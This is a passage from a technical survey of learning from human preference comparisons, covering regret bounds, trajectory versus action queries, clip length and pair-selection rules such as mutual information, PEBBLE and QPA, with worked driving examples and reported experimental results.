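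Participants rated the method significantly better than random timing on all five scales. Its ratings differed significantly from those of the novelty rule only for asking at important decision points. Participants therefore noticed the better timing, but the study doesn't establish that they preferred the resulting drive.

The paper describes two limits on the method's use. People can easily imagine "slow down", but not a particular combination of joint movements in a robot arm. The researchers propose showing both actions in a simulator, which would make the question resemble a choice between two short replays. In their own test, a real arm pushed a cup to a target location, and a simulated expert gave the answers. The method also needs an answer immediately, and a driver in city traffic may not have time to give one. A car could ask earlier if it could predict its questions several steps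 ahead, but the researchers have not built this.

### How many answers guarantee a good policy

A learner can use the value of information to decide whether a question is worthwhile now, but not to predict how many questions it will ask in total or how well it will end up driving. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove limits on both in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. They measure performance by *cumulative regret*, the total value the learner loses during training compared with a benchmark such as always taking the best action.

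The first algorithm, AURORA, deals with a series of $T$ separate decisions. It keeps every hypothesis about the supervisor's preferences that fits the supervisor's past answers reasonably well. In each new situation, it lists the actions that rank first under at least one of these hypotheses. If only one action is on the list, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise it draws two from the list and asks the supervisor to compare them. It draws at random at first, then favours the actions that look best once its estimated losses reach a certain level.

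Let $\Delta$ be the smallest margin by which the best action beats the runner-up in any situation. Let $d$ be the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each result could still surprise a learner that knew all the earlier ones. Leaving out logarithms and the number of actions, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\{\sqrt{T},\ d/\Delta\}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim \min\{T,\ d^2/\Delta^2\}.$$

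If the best action is always clearly better, the number of questions almost stops growing, no matter how long the learner continues. The learner asks only when its hypotheses disagree by at least $\Delta$, and $d$ limits how often that can happen. But halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound on the number of questions, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm with similarly low worst-case regret can avoid this dependence on $\Delta$.

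AURORA therefore queries the supervisor most persistently about actions that are close in value, where a wrong choice loses the least. If two actions differ by 0.01 points, it keeps querying for as long as either could be the best. A learner with a threshold of 0.05 on the value of information would pick one and stop querying, since the answer could gain it at most 0.01 points. The threshold saves the supervisor's time, but the learner has no guarantee of finding the best action.

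AURORAE extends the algorithm to whole drives by running a separate copy of AURORA for each time step. The supervisor judges an action by the return they would expect if they took over the driving afterwards. The learner can use these judgements to become better than its supervisor. For example, a supervisor who usually waits behind trucks may still recognise that overtaking this one and then driving as usual would be better. The learner adopts the better action at every step, while a learner that copied the supervisor would wait. Regret is measured here against the supervisor's own driving, and these improvements lower the bound on it through a separate term.

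The guarantee has conditions that would be hard to meet on a road. One of the hypotheses has to describe the supervisor's preferences correctly. While learning, AURORAE also carries out one of the two actions at random, even if the supervisor has just rejected that action. Sekhari and colleagues leave a practical implementation for future work.

### Finding the best continuation first

Another approach works backward from the end of the task, so that actions are compared with the best continuation following each one. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this with BSAD, an algorithm that fits no reward model. BSAD first compares actions at the last step, where nothing follows. Once one action in every state has clearly beaten all the others, the algorithm fixes those choices and moves back a step. Comparisons at the second-to-last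 step then include the best last step, and the process repeats back to the start.

To compare two actions in the same state, the learner produces a batch of continuations after each, and the supervisor says which batch is better on average. Comparing single continuations can favor the worse action even if the supervisor makes no errors. Suppose one action earns 10 points one time in ten and 0.9 points otherwise, while another always earns 1 point. The first is worth 1.81 points on average but loses 90% of single comparisons, so collecting more of them only makes the learner more confident in the wrong action. With seven continuations in each batch, the first action has a better than even chance of winning. In an experiment on a problem of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that BSAD settled on the worse policy with batches of two or four, and found the best one with larger batches.

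Rare disasters require much larger batches. If overtaking ends in a collision one time in a thousand, the supervisor would have to watch about 700 overtakes to have an even chance of seeing a collision. In smaller batches, overtaking would usually look better than staying behind the truck, even with a collision penalty of 5,000 points. A supervisor who answers a plain action query can take the danger into account without seeing a crash, provided they know about it.

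If the batches are large enough, BSAD finds the exact best policy with any desired level of confidence. The number of trial runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of states, but with the cube of both the number of actions and the number of steps. An earlier algorithm, PEPS, which Abdelkareem and colleagues describe, guarantees a nearly best policy, and its bound grows with at least the square of the number of states. Zhang, Wei and Ying conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards. But their proof assumes a supervisor who always identifies the better batch, and their experiment had only two steps.

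### Preferences without a hidden reward

All these guarantees assume that the supervisor's choices are consistent enough for a best action to exist. But a supervisor might prefer overtaking to slowing down, slowing down to changing lanes, and changing lanes to overtaking. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, allow such cycles and even let preferences change arbitrarily from one run to the next. They score each action by its *Borda score*, the probability that it would be preferred to an action drawn at random. At least one action always has the highest score, though all three tie if the preferences in the cycle are equally strong.

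The learner compares two options in every state it visits, and the pair it shows can affect which state comes next. For example, a website might show a user two items and record which one the user clicks. The best achievable regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ runs, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in AURORA's worst case. Cutting the average regret per run to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many runs when regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, and 100 times as many when it grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Part of the regret arises because an informative comparison may also lead to a bad state. In the problem used to prove the lower bound, every informative comparison leaves the learner in a bad state for the rest of the run.

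In this model, the learner adds up the Borda scores from every state it passes through, so it treats each answer as a judgement of the current step alone. If the supervisor already takes later consequences into account, the learner will count them twice, the same mistake that made the courier keep the parcel.

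## Choosing between two replayed trajectories

To answer an action query, the supervisor has to imagine what each action would lead to. With a trajectory query, the learner has already run its policy and recorded the outcome. If an overtake ended in a collision, the supervisor sees it, provided the clip is long enough.

Replays let the supervisor answer later instead of while the car is moving, watch a clip again, or say that they cannot tell. In the experiments for *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, the training program saved each pair of clips as short animations and paused until a person had compared them. The delay also let the researchers shuffle clips from two rival methods, so the person did not know which one they were judging. Comparing clips of a simulated hopping robot took each person about five minutes, or about twenty including the waiting.

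The supervisor can take time to choose without adding risk, because the car has already driven both trajectories. But the car had to take any risks while recording them, including performing a reckless overtake that the supervisor could have rejected in advance if the learner had used an action query.

### Two short runs from one starting state

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a learner that picks a starting state, runs two policies from it in a simulator and shows the supervisor both runs. The runs are short, typically ten steps. Because they start in the same state, any difference between them comes from the policies or from chance.

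This learner has no reward model. It assumes that the supervisor has a target policy $\theta^*$ in mind and prefers the run that is closer to what the target policy would have done. The distance between two runs is the difference between their states plus the difference between their actions, added up over all the steps. Let $d(\xi,\theta^*)$ be the average distance between a run $\xi$ and the runs that the target policy would produce from the same start. Then

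$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta^*) - d(\xi_1,\theta^*)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry one, and $\sigma$ measures how error-prone the supervisor is. With $\sigma = 1$, a supervisor picks a run at distance 2 over one at distance 3 in 84% of cases, but over one at distance 2.1 in only 54%.

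Closeness to a target can be a poor measure of quality. A car that misses the truck by ten centimetres and a car that scrapes it follow almost the same path, so the model predicts that a supervisor is about equally likely to choose either, although any supervisor would have a clear preference. A run that improves on the target policy also counts as a deviation from it.

The learner cannot calculate a probability for every possible policy. It draws a sample in which policies that fit the answers well appear more often, and uses the most probable policy it finds. It also needs the sample to choose its questions, for which Wilson and colleagues tested two rules:

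- *Query by Disagreement* draws a starting state and two policies from the sample. If their runs would differ by more than a threshold, the learner shows them. Otherwise it draws again. With $\sigma = 1$ the threshold is about 1.64. If one of the two policies were the target and left nothing to chance, the supervisor would then pick its run at least 95% of the time.
- *Expected Belief Change* prepares many candidate pairs and calculates how much each possible answer would change the probabilities of the policies. The learner asks about the pair with the largest expected change. This takes roughly ten times as much computation.

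A change of belief is not always useful. In the earlier example of the bold and the cautious driver, asking the same question a second time had no value. The second answer would still change the two probabilities by an average total of 0.29, compared with 0.8 for the first, so a learner using Expected Belief Change might ask again.

The researchers tested both rules on four simulated tasks and compared them with random questions. The learner found the target policy in every task, even with random questions. But for the underpowered car climbing out of a valley, it needed more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by Expected Belief Change. Choosing questions also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. Many policies in these tasks produce nearly identical behaviour, so random pairs tended to look alike and to repeat earlier ones.

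Selecting which pairs to show, instead of drawing them at random, made little difference in the other two tasks. A two-link robot learned to swing up into a handstand after only 25 random pairs, which left little room for improvement. On a bicycle, most positions lead to a fall that no steering can prevent. The researchers therefore started the runs close to balance, where even random pairs usually showed a clear difference.

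A program that knew the target policy answered in place of a person, and its errors followed the formula above. The experiments therefore show that the learner can recover a policy when its model of the supervisor is exactly right.

### A new trajectory against the best so far

In *APRIL*, the supervisor ranks each new complete trajectory against the best one so far. To generalise from these rankings, the learner needs a description of each trajectory. Akrour and colleagues cluster similar sensor and motor readings and record the share of time the trajectory spends in each cluster. A drive might be 60% following the truck, 10% in the oncoming lane and 30% on open road. If $u$ is this list of shares, the value of the drive is a weighted sum $w \cdot u$, with unknown weights $w$. Each ranking rules out some possible values of $w$.

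The learner then has to decide which policy to show next. For a candidate trajectory $u$ and the best one so far, $u_{\text{best}}$, it calculates the *expected utility of selection*, averaged over all weights that fit the rankings:

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\big].$$

Suppose two sets of weights remain, each with a probability of 50%, and the best drive so far is worth 5 under both. A slightly smoother version would be worth 5.5 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 5.5. A bold drive would be worth 8 under one set and 1 under the other. Its average value is only 4.5, but the supervisor would keep the old drive if the bold one turned out worse. Its expected utility of selection is therefore (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, so the learner shows the bold drive. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information in action queries, but applied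 to whole trajectories and assuming a supervisor who never errs. It doesn't account for the consequences of carrying out a bad drive.

With dozens of weights, the exact average takes too long to compute. The learner instead fits one set of weights as if the supervisor had preferred the new trajectory and another as if they had kept the old one, then combines the two. In an artificial test, this approximation gave results close to those of a much slower estimate, but it became less accurate as the number of weights rose from 10 to 100.

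Akrour and colleagues tested *APRIL* on the underpowered car and on simulated cancer treatment, and compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds to find the best policy for the car and two for the treatment. *APRIL* matched this performance after 15 rounds on both tasks, with one ranking per round. A general-purpose optimiser did not match it on either task in the rounds allowed.

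A program again gave the answers, preferring the car that reached the hilltop sooner, or came closest to it, and the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. A complete trajectory always shows these results, but a person may react to something else. Akrour and colleagues note that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of one fragment. Describing trajectories by time shares also discards the order of events, so a drive that brakes before pulling out can have the same description as one that brakes afterwards.

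### Recorded clips and a reward model

Christiano and colleagues replaced complete trajectories with clips of one to two seconds and collected answers from people. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who chooses one, declares a tie or says that they cannot tell.
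3. The reward model trains on all recent answers, and the policy uses the updated predictions.

The policy trains on predicted rewards, so it can learn from millions of steps that nobody has watched. Later methods also rescore stored experience each time the reward model changes.

The contractors who compared the clips took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They gave 700 answers for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips for an Atari game contain at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million the learner took.

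The researchers hid each task's true reward from the learner and compared training with human answers, with answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with the true reward itself. On the robot tasks, training with 700 answers came close to training with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most Atari games, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program.

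Human answers did better in two tasks. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it more than the small bonus for standing in the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom receives points to learn from. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing. The resulting policy outperformed one trained on the true score with the standard algorithm A3C, and roughly equalled the results of DQN, another standard algorithm.

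The clearest failure was Q*bert, a game in which a character hops between blocks to change their colour. With human answers, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the learner did worse than it did when trained on the true score, even when the program gave the answers. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

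The contractors also followed written criteria for every task rather than their own tastes. For example, they were told to prefer the hopping robot that moved further to the right and, if the two were about equal, the one that was higher up. Before comparing Atari clips, they played for five minutes. These experiments therefore test how well people can apply a stated goal to short clips. The researchers gave the answers themselves for three behaviours that had no existing reward. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars.

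The questions have to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because the early clips didn't show what a better policy would do. In Pong, some learners trained this way avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### How long a clip should be

People can compare short clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times as much human time. But shortening clips eventually stops saving time, because people need a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip. For longer clips, answering time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers chose the shortest length in that range. Longer clips gave more information per answer but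 less per frame, and single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks.

A short clip can also end before the consequences appear. To get out of the valley, the underpowered car must first reverse up the opposite slope. A supervisor who sees ten steps of reversing will approve only if they already know that this is necessary. Wilson and colleagues' simulated supervisor had this knowledge built in, because it compared every step with the target policy. The 50 pairs that the learner selected contained 1,000 steps in total, as many as a single trajectory in *APRIL* could contain. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they could see, which spared them from having to predict what came next. This makes answers more uniform, but it can favour a clip that ends just before a crash.

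A longer clip shows more consequences but makes credit assignment harder, because it is less clear which moment mattered. Knox and colleagues suspect that longer clips partly make up for this by showing rarer combinations of events. In their tests, the improvement from longer clips ranged from large to none.

*SP3O*, which trains the policy directly from clip comparisons without a reward model, expresses another part of the trade-off as a formula. Suppose the supervisor has time to watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps. They judge each clip by its rewards plus a guess about what will follow, and the guess may be wrong by up to $\nu$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the learner's estimate of how good its policy is satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$,

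$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer clips leave time for fewer comparisons. The second shrinks because the uncertain future begins later and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces its weight. The best length lies between the extremes and increases with $N$, since a supervisor with more time can watch longer clips. The researchers found the same pattern with a simulated running robot when they tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps. Their simulated supervisor answered every question 50 times, which few people would be willing to do.

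### Where the clips start and end

Starting both clips in the same state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can restart from any state and someone who knows which states are worth starting from. Christiano and colleagues had neither. They note that in a complex environment, the learner could never reach most randomly chosen states, and good behaviour visits only a small part of those it can reach. Their clips therefore start wherever the learner happened to be. The contractors comparing the clips were told to ignore how the learner got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left.

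People may find it hard to ignore the situation a clip shows. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, studied a robot arm that has to grasp a window handle and then pull it. When people compared clips from expert runs, they clearly preferred those from later in the task. A preference for pulling over reaching does not help the learner decide how to reach, so *STAIR* pairs clips from the same stage. It estimates how easily the learner's current policy gets from the states in one clip to those in the other, and treats the clips as belonging to the same stage if the policy does so easily.

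On a door-opening task with 2,000 answers from a program, this learner succeeded 78% of the time and PEBBLE 29%. PEBBLE is an earlier method that selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. With 10,000 answers, the success rates were 100% and 93%. The program added up true rewards, so mismatched stages could not make its answers less accurate, and the improvement came from more informative pairs. In a separate test, people judged that the new method's pairs showed the same stage more often than PEBBLE's did, but this does not establish that people would answer more accurately.

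Clips can also end in the same state. The supervisor then expects the same future after both, so those expectations cancel out of the comparison. If two drives end in the open lane ahead of the truck, a supervisor who is optimistic about the road beyond and one who is pessimistic should agree on which drive was better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* reports that selecting such pairs speeds up learning, although its method can also learn from clips that end in different states.

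### Two recordings or one recording and a memory

Wilson et al. and Christiano et al. show two recordings for every question. In *APRIL*, only one recording is new, and the supervisor compares it with a drive they have already seen. For long drives, this nearly halves the viewing time, but only if the supervisor remembers the earlier drive well enough. The *APRIL* experiments provide no evidence about human memory because a program gave the answers.

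Always comparing with the best drive so far also makes a mistake more harmful. If the supervisor wrongly prefers a new drive, it becomes the standard for the next comparison, and the learner rules out weights that were correct. Akrour's group allowed for such errors in their later method, *Programming by Feedback*. Replaying the old drive next to the new one would let the supervisor rely less on memory, but it would require more viewing.

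### Training a real drone

The loop of short clips, human answers and a reward model is still in use. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used it to teach a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Training took place in a simulator, with clips of 1.25 seconds and five reward models. The main change is in the response formula, which divides the difference in predicted reward between two clips by the amount of disagreement among the models:

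$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average predicted return of a clip and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty from disagreement between the models. Wilson and colleagues used the same curve, but $\sigma$ now stands for the learner's uncertainty instead of the supervisor's errors. When the models disagree strongly, the prediction moves towards 50%.

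With 1,000 answers from a program, the method reached 88% of the score achieved by training with a hand-written reward, while a standard version of the loop reached 55%. Each figure averages three runs that varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

One person then compared 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and answering together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies trained on the program's answers and on the hand-written reward. The researchers also used human answers alone to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

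The person who wrote the reward by hand agreed with it on only 60.7% of the loop comparisons, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. Some of the disagreement could also come from inconsistent choices, since clips of similar quality are hard to tell apart and the study had only one annotator. The researchers acknowledge that a person watching the clips can see the drone's path but not its exact rotation rates or energy use. Judgements also depend on the camera angle, since from some angles a robot hand can appear to grasp an object without touching it.

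## Selecting pairs and reusing answers so that fewer questions are needed

Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 answers for each Atari game. A learner can use fewer if it selects more informative pairs or gets more training out of each answer.

### Volume removal

Suppose the learner assigns a 60% probability to the driver being bold and 40% to the driver being cautious, and can show either of two pairs of clips. One pair contains an overtake and a wait. The other contains two overtakes that differ by a centimetre, which neither type of driver could tell apart.

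*Volume removal*, an early rule for choosing between such questions, selects the one likely to eliminate the most probability. When the learner applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the updated probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The volume removed is the difference between that sum and 1.

| | Overtake or wait | Two near-identical overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold driver picks the first clip | 95% | 50% |
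| Cautious driver picks the first clip | 5% | 50% |
| Learner's forecast for the first clip | 59% | 50% |
| Average volume removed | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "bold" if the first clip wins | 97% | 60% |
| Probability of "bold" if the second clip wins | 7% | 60% |

The rule picks the pair that nobody can tell apart. Either answer halves both probabilities, which removes half the volume, but rescaling returns them to 60% and 40%. In general, if the learner expects the first option to win with probability $p$, the average volume removed is $2p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, whether the learner can't predict the answer because it knows little about the supervisor or because the supervisor would have to guess. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that a pair of identical options is always among the best questions under this rule. Excluding exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, since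 options that differ by only a centimetre would still be allowed.

### Mutual information and disagreement

*Asking Easy Questions* replaces volume removal with *mutual information*, the amount of information about the reward $r$ that the learner can expect from an answer:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 answer and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the supervisor's answer. The second is the supervisor's uncertainty, averaged over the rewards they might have in mind. For the overtake and the wait, the difference is 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.69 bits. For the two near-identical overtakes, it is 1 − 1 = 0. A question therefore scores well only if the learner cannot predict the answer and the supervisor can give it easily. The learner can also stop asking once no remaining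 question is worth the effort of answering.

The second term depends on how reliable the learner assumes the supervisor to be. If the learner assumes the supervisor never errs, the term is zero for any two options that differ at all, and the merging car again asks about 24.9 and 25.1 mph. Mutual information, unlike the value of information, also counts information that would not change the learner's actions.

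A neural network can represent too many rewards to average over, so Christiano and colleagues instead selected the pairs on which the predictions of their several networks varied most. This *disagreement* rule also rejects pairs of near-identical clips, because every network predicts about 50% for them. But it ignores how confident the predictions are. Predictions of 99% and 59% differ by as much as predictions of 70% and 30%, yet the mutual information is 0.21 bits in the first case and 0.12 in the second. It is higher in the first case because the 99% prediction implies that the supervisor would find the question very easy.

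An even simpler rule selects the pairs with the highest predicted entropy, those whose forecast is closest to 50/50. It has the same weakness as volume removal.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as one network and still provides only five samples of what the supervisor might want. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a cheaper way to get many samples. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works in four stages:

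1. It trains a single network on a few initial answers and records how the weights change during training.
2. It finds the 200 directions that account for most of the change. From then on, it considers only reward models that differ from the trained network along these directions.
3. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the 200 coordinates and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements.
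4. It draws 100 reward models from this distribution and uses them to calculate the mutual information of each candidate pair.

The saving comes from using a smaller distribution. Describing how the uncertainties of 5,000 weights are related would require a table with 25 million entries, but 200 directions require only 40,000. The learner also updates on the latest answer alone, whereas the competing methods retrained on all earlier answers each time.

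Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on recorded trajectories from 12 simulated tasks. A program answered 60 questions per task according to the Bradley-Terry model. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers as well as or better than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble.

Selecting questions did not always help. Only mutual information did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. Disagreement and entropy each did worse for at least one method. The improved predictions also made little difference to behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the methods performed similarly, either as well as a policy trained on the true reward or slightly worse.

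The Gaussian distribution also assumes a single supervisor with a single set of preferences. None of the methods predicted well on answers from a crowd of human annotators.

### Exploring first and relabelling old experience

Selecting pairs only helps if the learner produces behavior worth comparing, which it rarely does at the start of training. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the learner explore before collecting any human feedback.

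During this phase, the learner earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert,$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in its experience buffer. A car trained this way would try many speeds and lanes without any notion of good driving. After 10,000 steps, the supervisor has a varied set of clips to compare. The learner then repeats three steps:

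1. It selects pairs of clips from the buffer, and the supervisor compares them.
2. It trains three reward models on all the answers so far.
3. It uses the updated models to recalculate the reward of every step in the buffer, and continues training its policy on the relabelled experience.

The third step, relabelling, is necessary because the learner trains on old experience as well as new. Suppose an early reward model gave tailgating a reward of 2, and later answers lower this to −1. If the buffer kept the old numbers, the learner would train on contradictory rewards for tailgating. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that discard old experience, but those algorithms need far more trial runs. Relabelling takes some computation but none of the supervisor's time.

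Lee and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 answers from a program. Relabelling greatly improved the learned walk, and exploring first improved it further. The number of answers varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Walking or running, three simulated robots | Program | 400 to 1,400 |
| Six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door | Program | 2,500 to 50,000 |
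| Swinging a pole on a cart | Researchers | 50 |
| Backflip by a hopping robot | Researchers | 50 |
| Waving a front leg, four-legged robot | Researchers | 200 |
| Walking naturally on two legs | Researchers | 200 |

With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE's walking and running robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with up to 2,100 answers. The results with human answers are more striking, given that Christiano and colleagues had used 900 answers for backflips. They are also less certain, because PEBBLE's own designers gave the answers and no score measured how good the new behaviours were.

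Lee and colleagues write that a learner should ideally choose questions by their value of information, but that calculating it would require predicting everything the improved policy might do. They instead tested two selection rules, disagreement and entropy, against random selection. Both rules beat random selection on the four-legged robot, but they made no difference on two simpler walking and running tasks and little difference on the easier robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE's advantage therefore comes more from having better clips and reusing them than from how it chooses among them.

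### Asking about what the learner does now

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why carefully selected questions often work about as well as random ones. Suppose a car has learned to stay on the road and now needs to learn how closely to follow a truck. Its buffer still contains clips from early training of it spinning across a field. The reward models disagree strongly about these clips because nobody has compared anything like them. A learner that selects by disagreement therefore asks which spin was better. The answer makes the reward models more accurate about driving in the field, where the car no longer goes, but doesn't help the car follow the truck.

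The researchers call this *query-policy misalignment*. They demonstrated it with only eight answers, in a task where a point had to cross a square in as few steps as possible. Clips chosen at random and clips chosen by disagreement both typically came from places that the current policy did not visit. In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE also selected clips with actions that the current policy was unlikely to take.

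A bound explains why accuracy elsewhere matters less. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error of the reward model and $\alpha$ the average error in calculating Q-values from it, both measured over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. The average error in the policy's Q-values is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

Only reward errors along the policy's path contribute to the Q-value error. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 along that path can add up to a Q-value error of 1.

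In the remedy, called QPA, the learner draws its pairs at random from its latest trajectories, usually the last ten, whereas PEBBLE's setup kept the last hundred. It also takes half of each batch of training data from these recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer, so that the policy trains more on behaviour the supervisor has just judged. To get more training data from each answer, the learner cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each pair the supervisor compared and gives them all that pair's label. This can mislabel a shorter pair if the cut removes the reason for the supervisor's choice, such as a collision in the last few frames.

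Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE, which selected by disagreement, over five runs per task. A program answered the questions.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
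| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The improvement is largest for the walking robot and small for the robot arm, where results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. These figures combine the effects of all three changes. In separate tests on the three walking and running tasks, choosing recent clips without the other two changes gave considerably better results than PEBBLE, so the selection accounts for at least part of the improvement. QPA also did better in a small test with 100 human answers, although the researchers gave those answers themselves.

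QPA asks random questions about the learner's current behaviour, without measuring uncertainty. These did better than questions selected from the whole buffer by more sophisticated methods, and performance fell when the researchers took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer. But pairs from a very small set of recent trajectories tend to look alike, which makes them less informative. QPA also relies on the learner's exploration to discover better behaviour, since it only asks the supervisor about what the learner already does. Results got worse when the researchers removed the part of the training algorithm that encourages varied actions.

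### Planning for informative behaviour

PEBBLE explores mainly before the first question, when nothing is known about the supervisor's preferences. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the learner continue to look for informative behaviour while it is asking questions. The learner trains several copies each of a reward model, a model of how its actions change the state, and a model of Q-values. Before each action, it imagines many possible futures and scores them by

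$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\big).$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward at each step and $\mu_q$ is the predicted Q-value after the last of $H$ imagined steps. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the state changes and the Q-value, and the $\lambda$ terms weight each uncertainty. The learner takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

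A car that follows this rule might try an unusually early lane change because its reward models predict different rewards for it, some of them high. The supervisor can then compare a clip of the result with another clip. The learner selects pairs in a similar way, favouring clips whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Once it has used up its questions, it stops planning and follows its learned policy. This optimistic planning suits a simulator better than a real road.

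The researchers tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with a program as supervisor. They averaged the success rate over all of training, so methods that succeeded early scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76%, compared with 63% for a version that planned without the uncertainty terms or the optimistic selection of pairs. Two earlier methods that do not plan averaged 61% and 62%. For opening a drawer, UBP2 reached 78% and the version without uncertainty reached 44%. For pressing a coffee machine's button, both earlier methods scored slightly higher than UBP2.

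Nabail and colleagues also removed one component at a time, with five runs per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain Q-values | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain state changes | 69.8% |
| No optimistic selection of pairs | 69.3% |

Uncertainty about the reward, the only one of the three that directly concerns what the supervisor wants, hardly mattered for planning. On the door-opening task, the learner did better without the bonus for reward uncertainty, reaching 85% instead of 71%. Most of the benefit came from learning how the world works and from choosing which clips to show.

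The selection rule also mattered. On door opening, selecting pairs by entropy produced an average success rate of 0.1%. One possible reason is that the rule selected pairs with predicted preferences close to 50/50 because both clips showed equally useless behaviour. UBP2 ranks pairs from the whole buffer, an approach that Hu and colleagues found wasteful. The two results may be compatible, because clips with high predicted reward are likely to show behaviour the learner is moving towards.

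### Extra comparisons from a chain of answers

If a supervisor prefers drive A to drive B and drive B to drive C, the learner can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues use this inference in SeqRank, which they present in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SeqRank has two versions. In the chain version, the supervisor compares each new clip with the previous one. In the champion version, which the researchers call root comparison, the supervisor compares each new clip with the best so far, as in *APRIL*.

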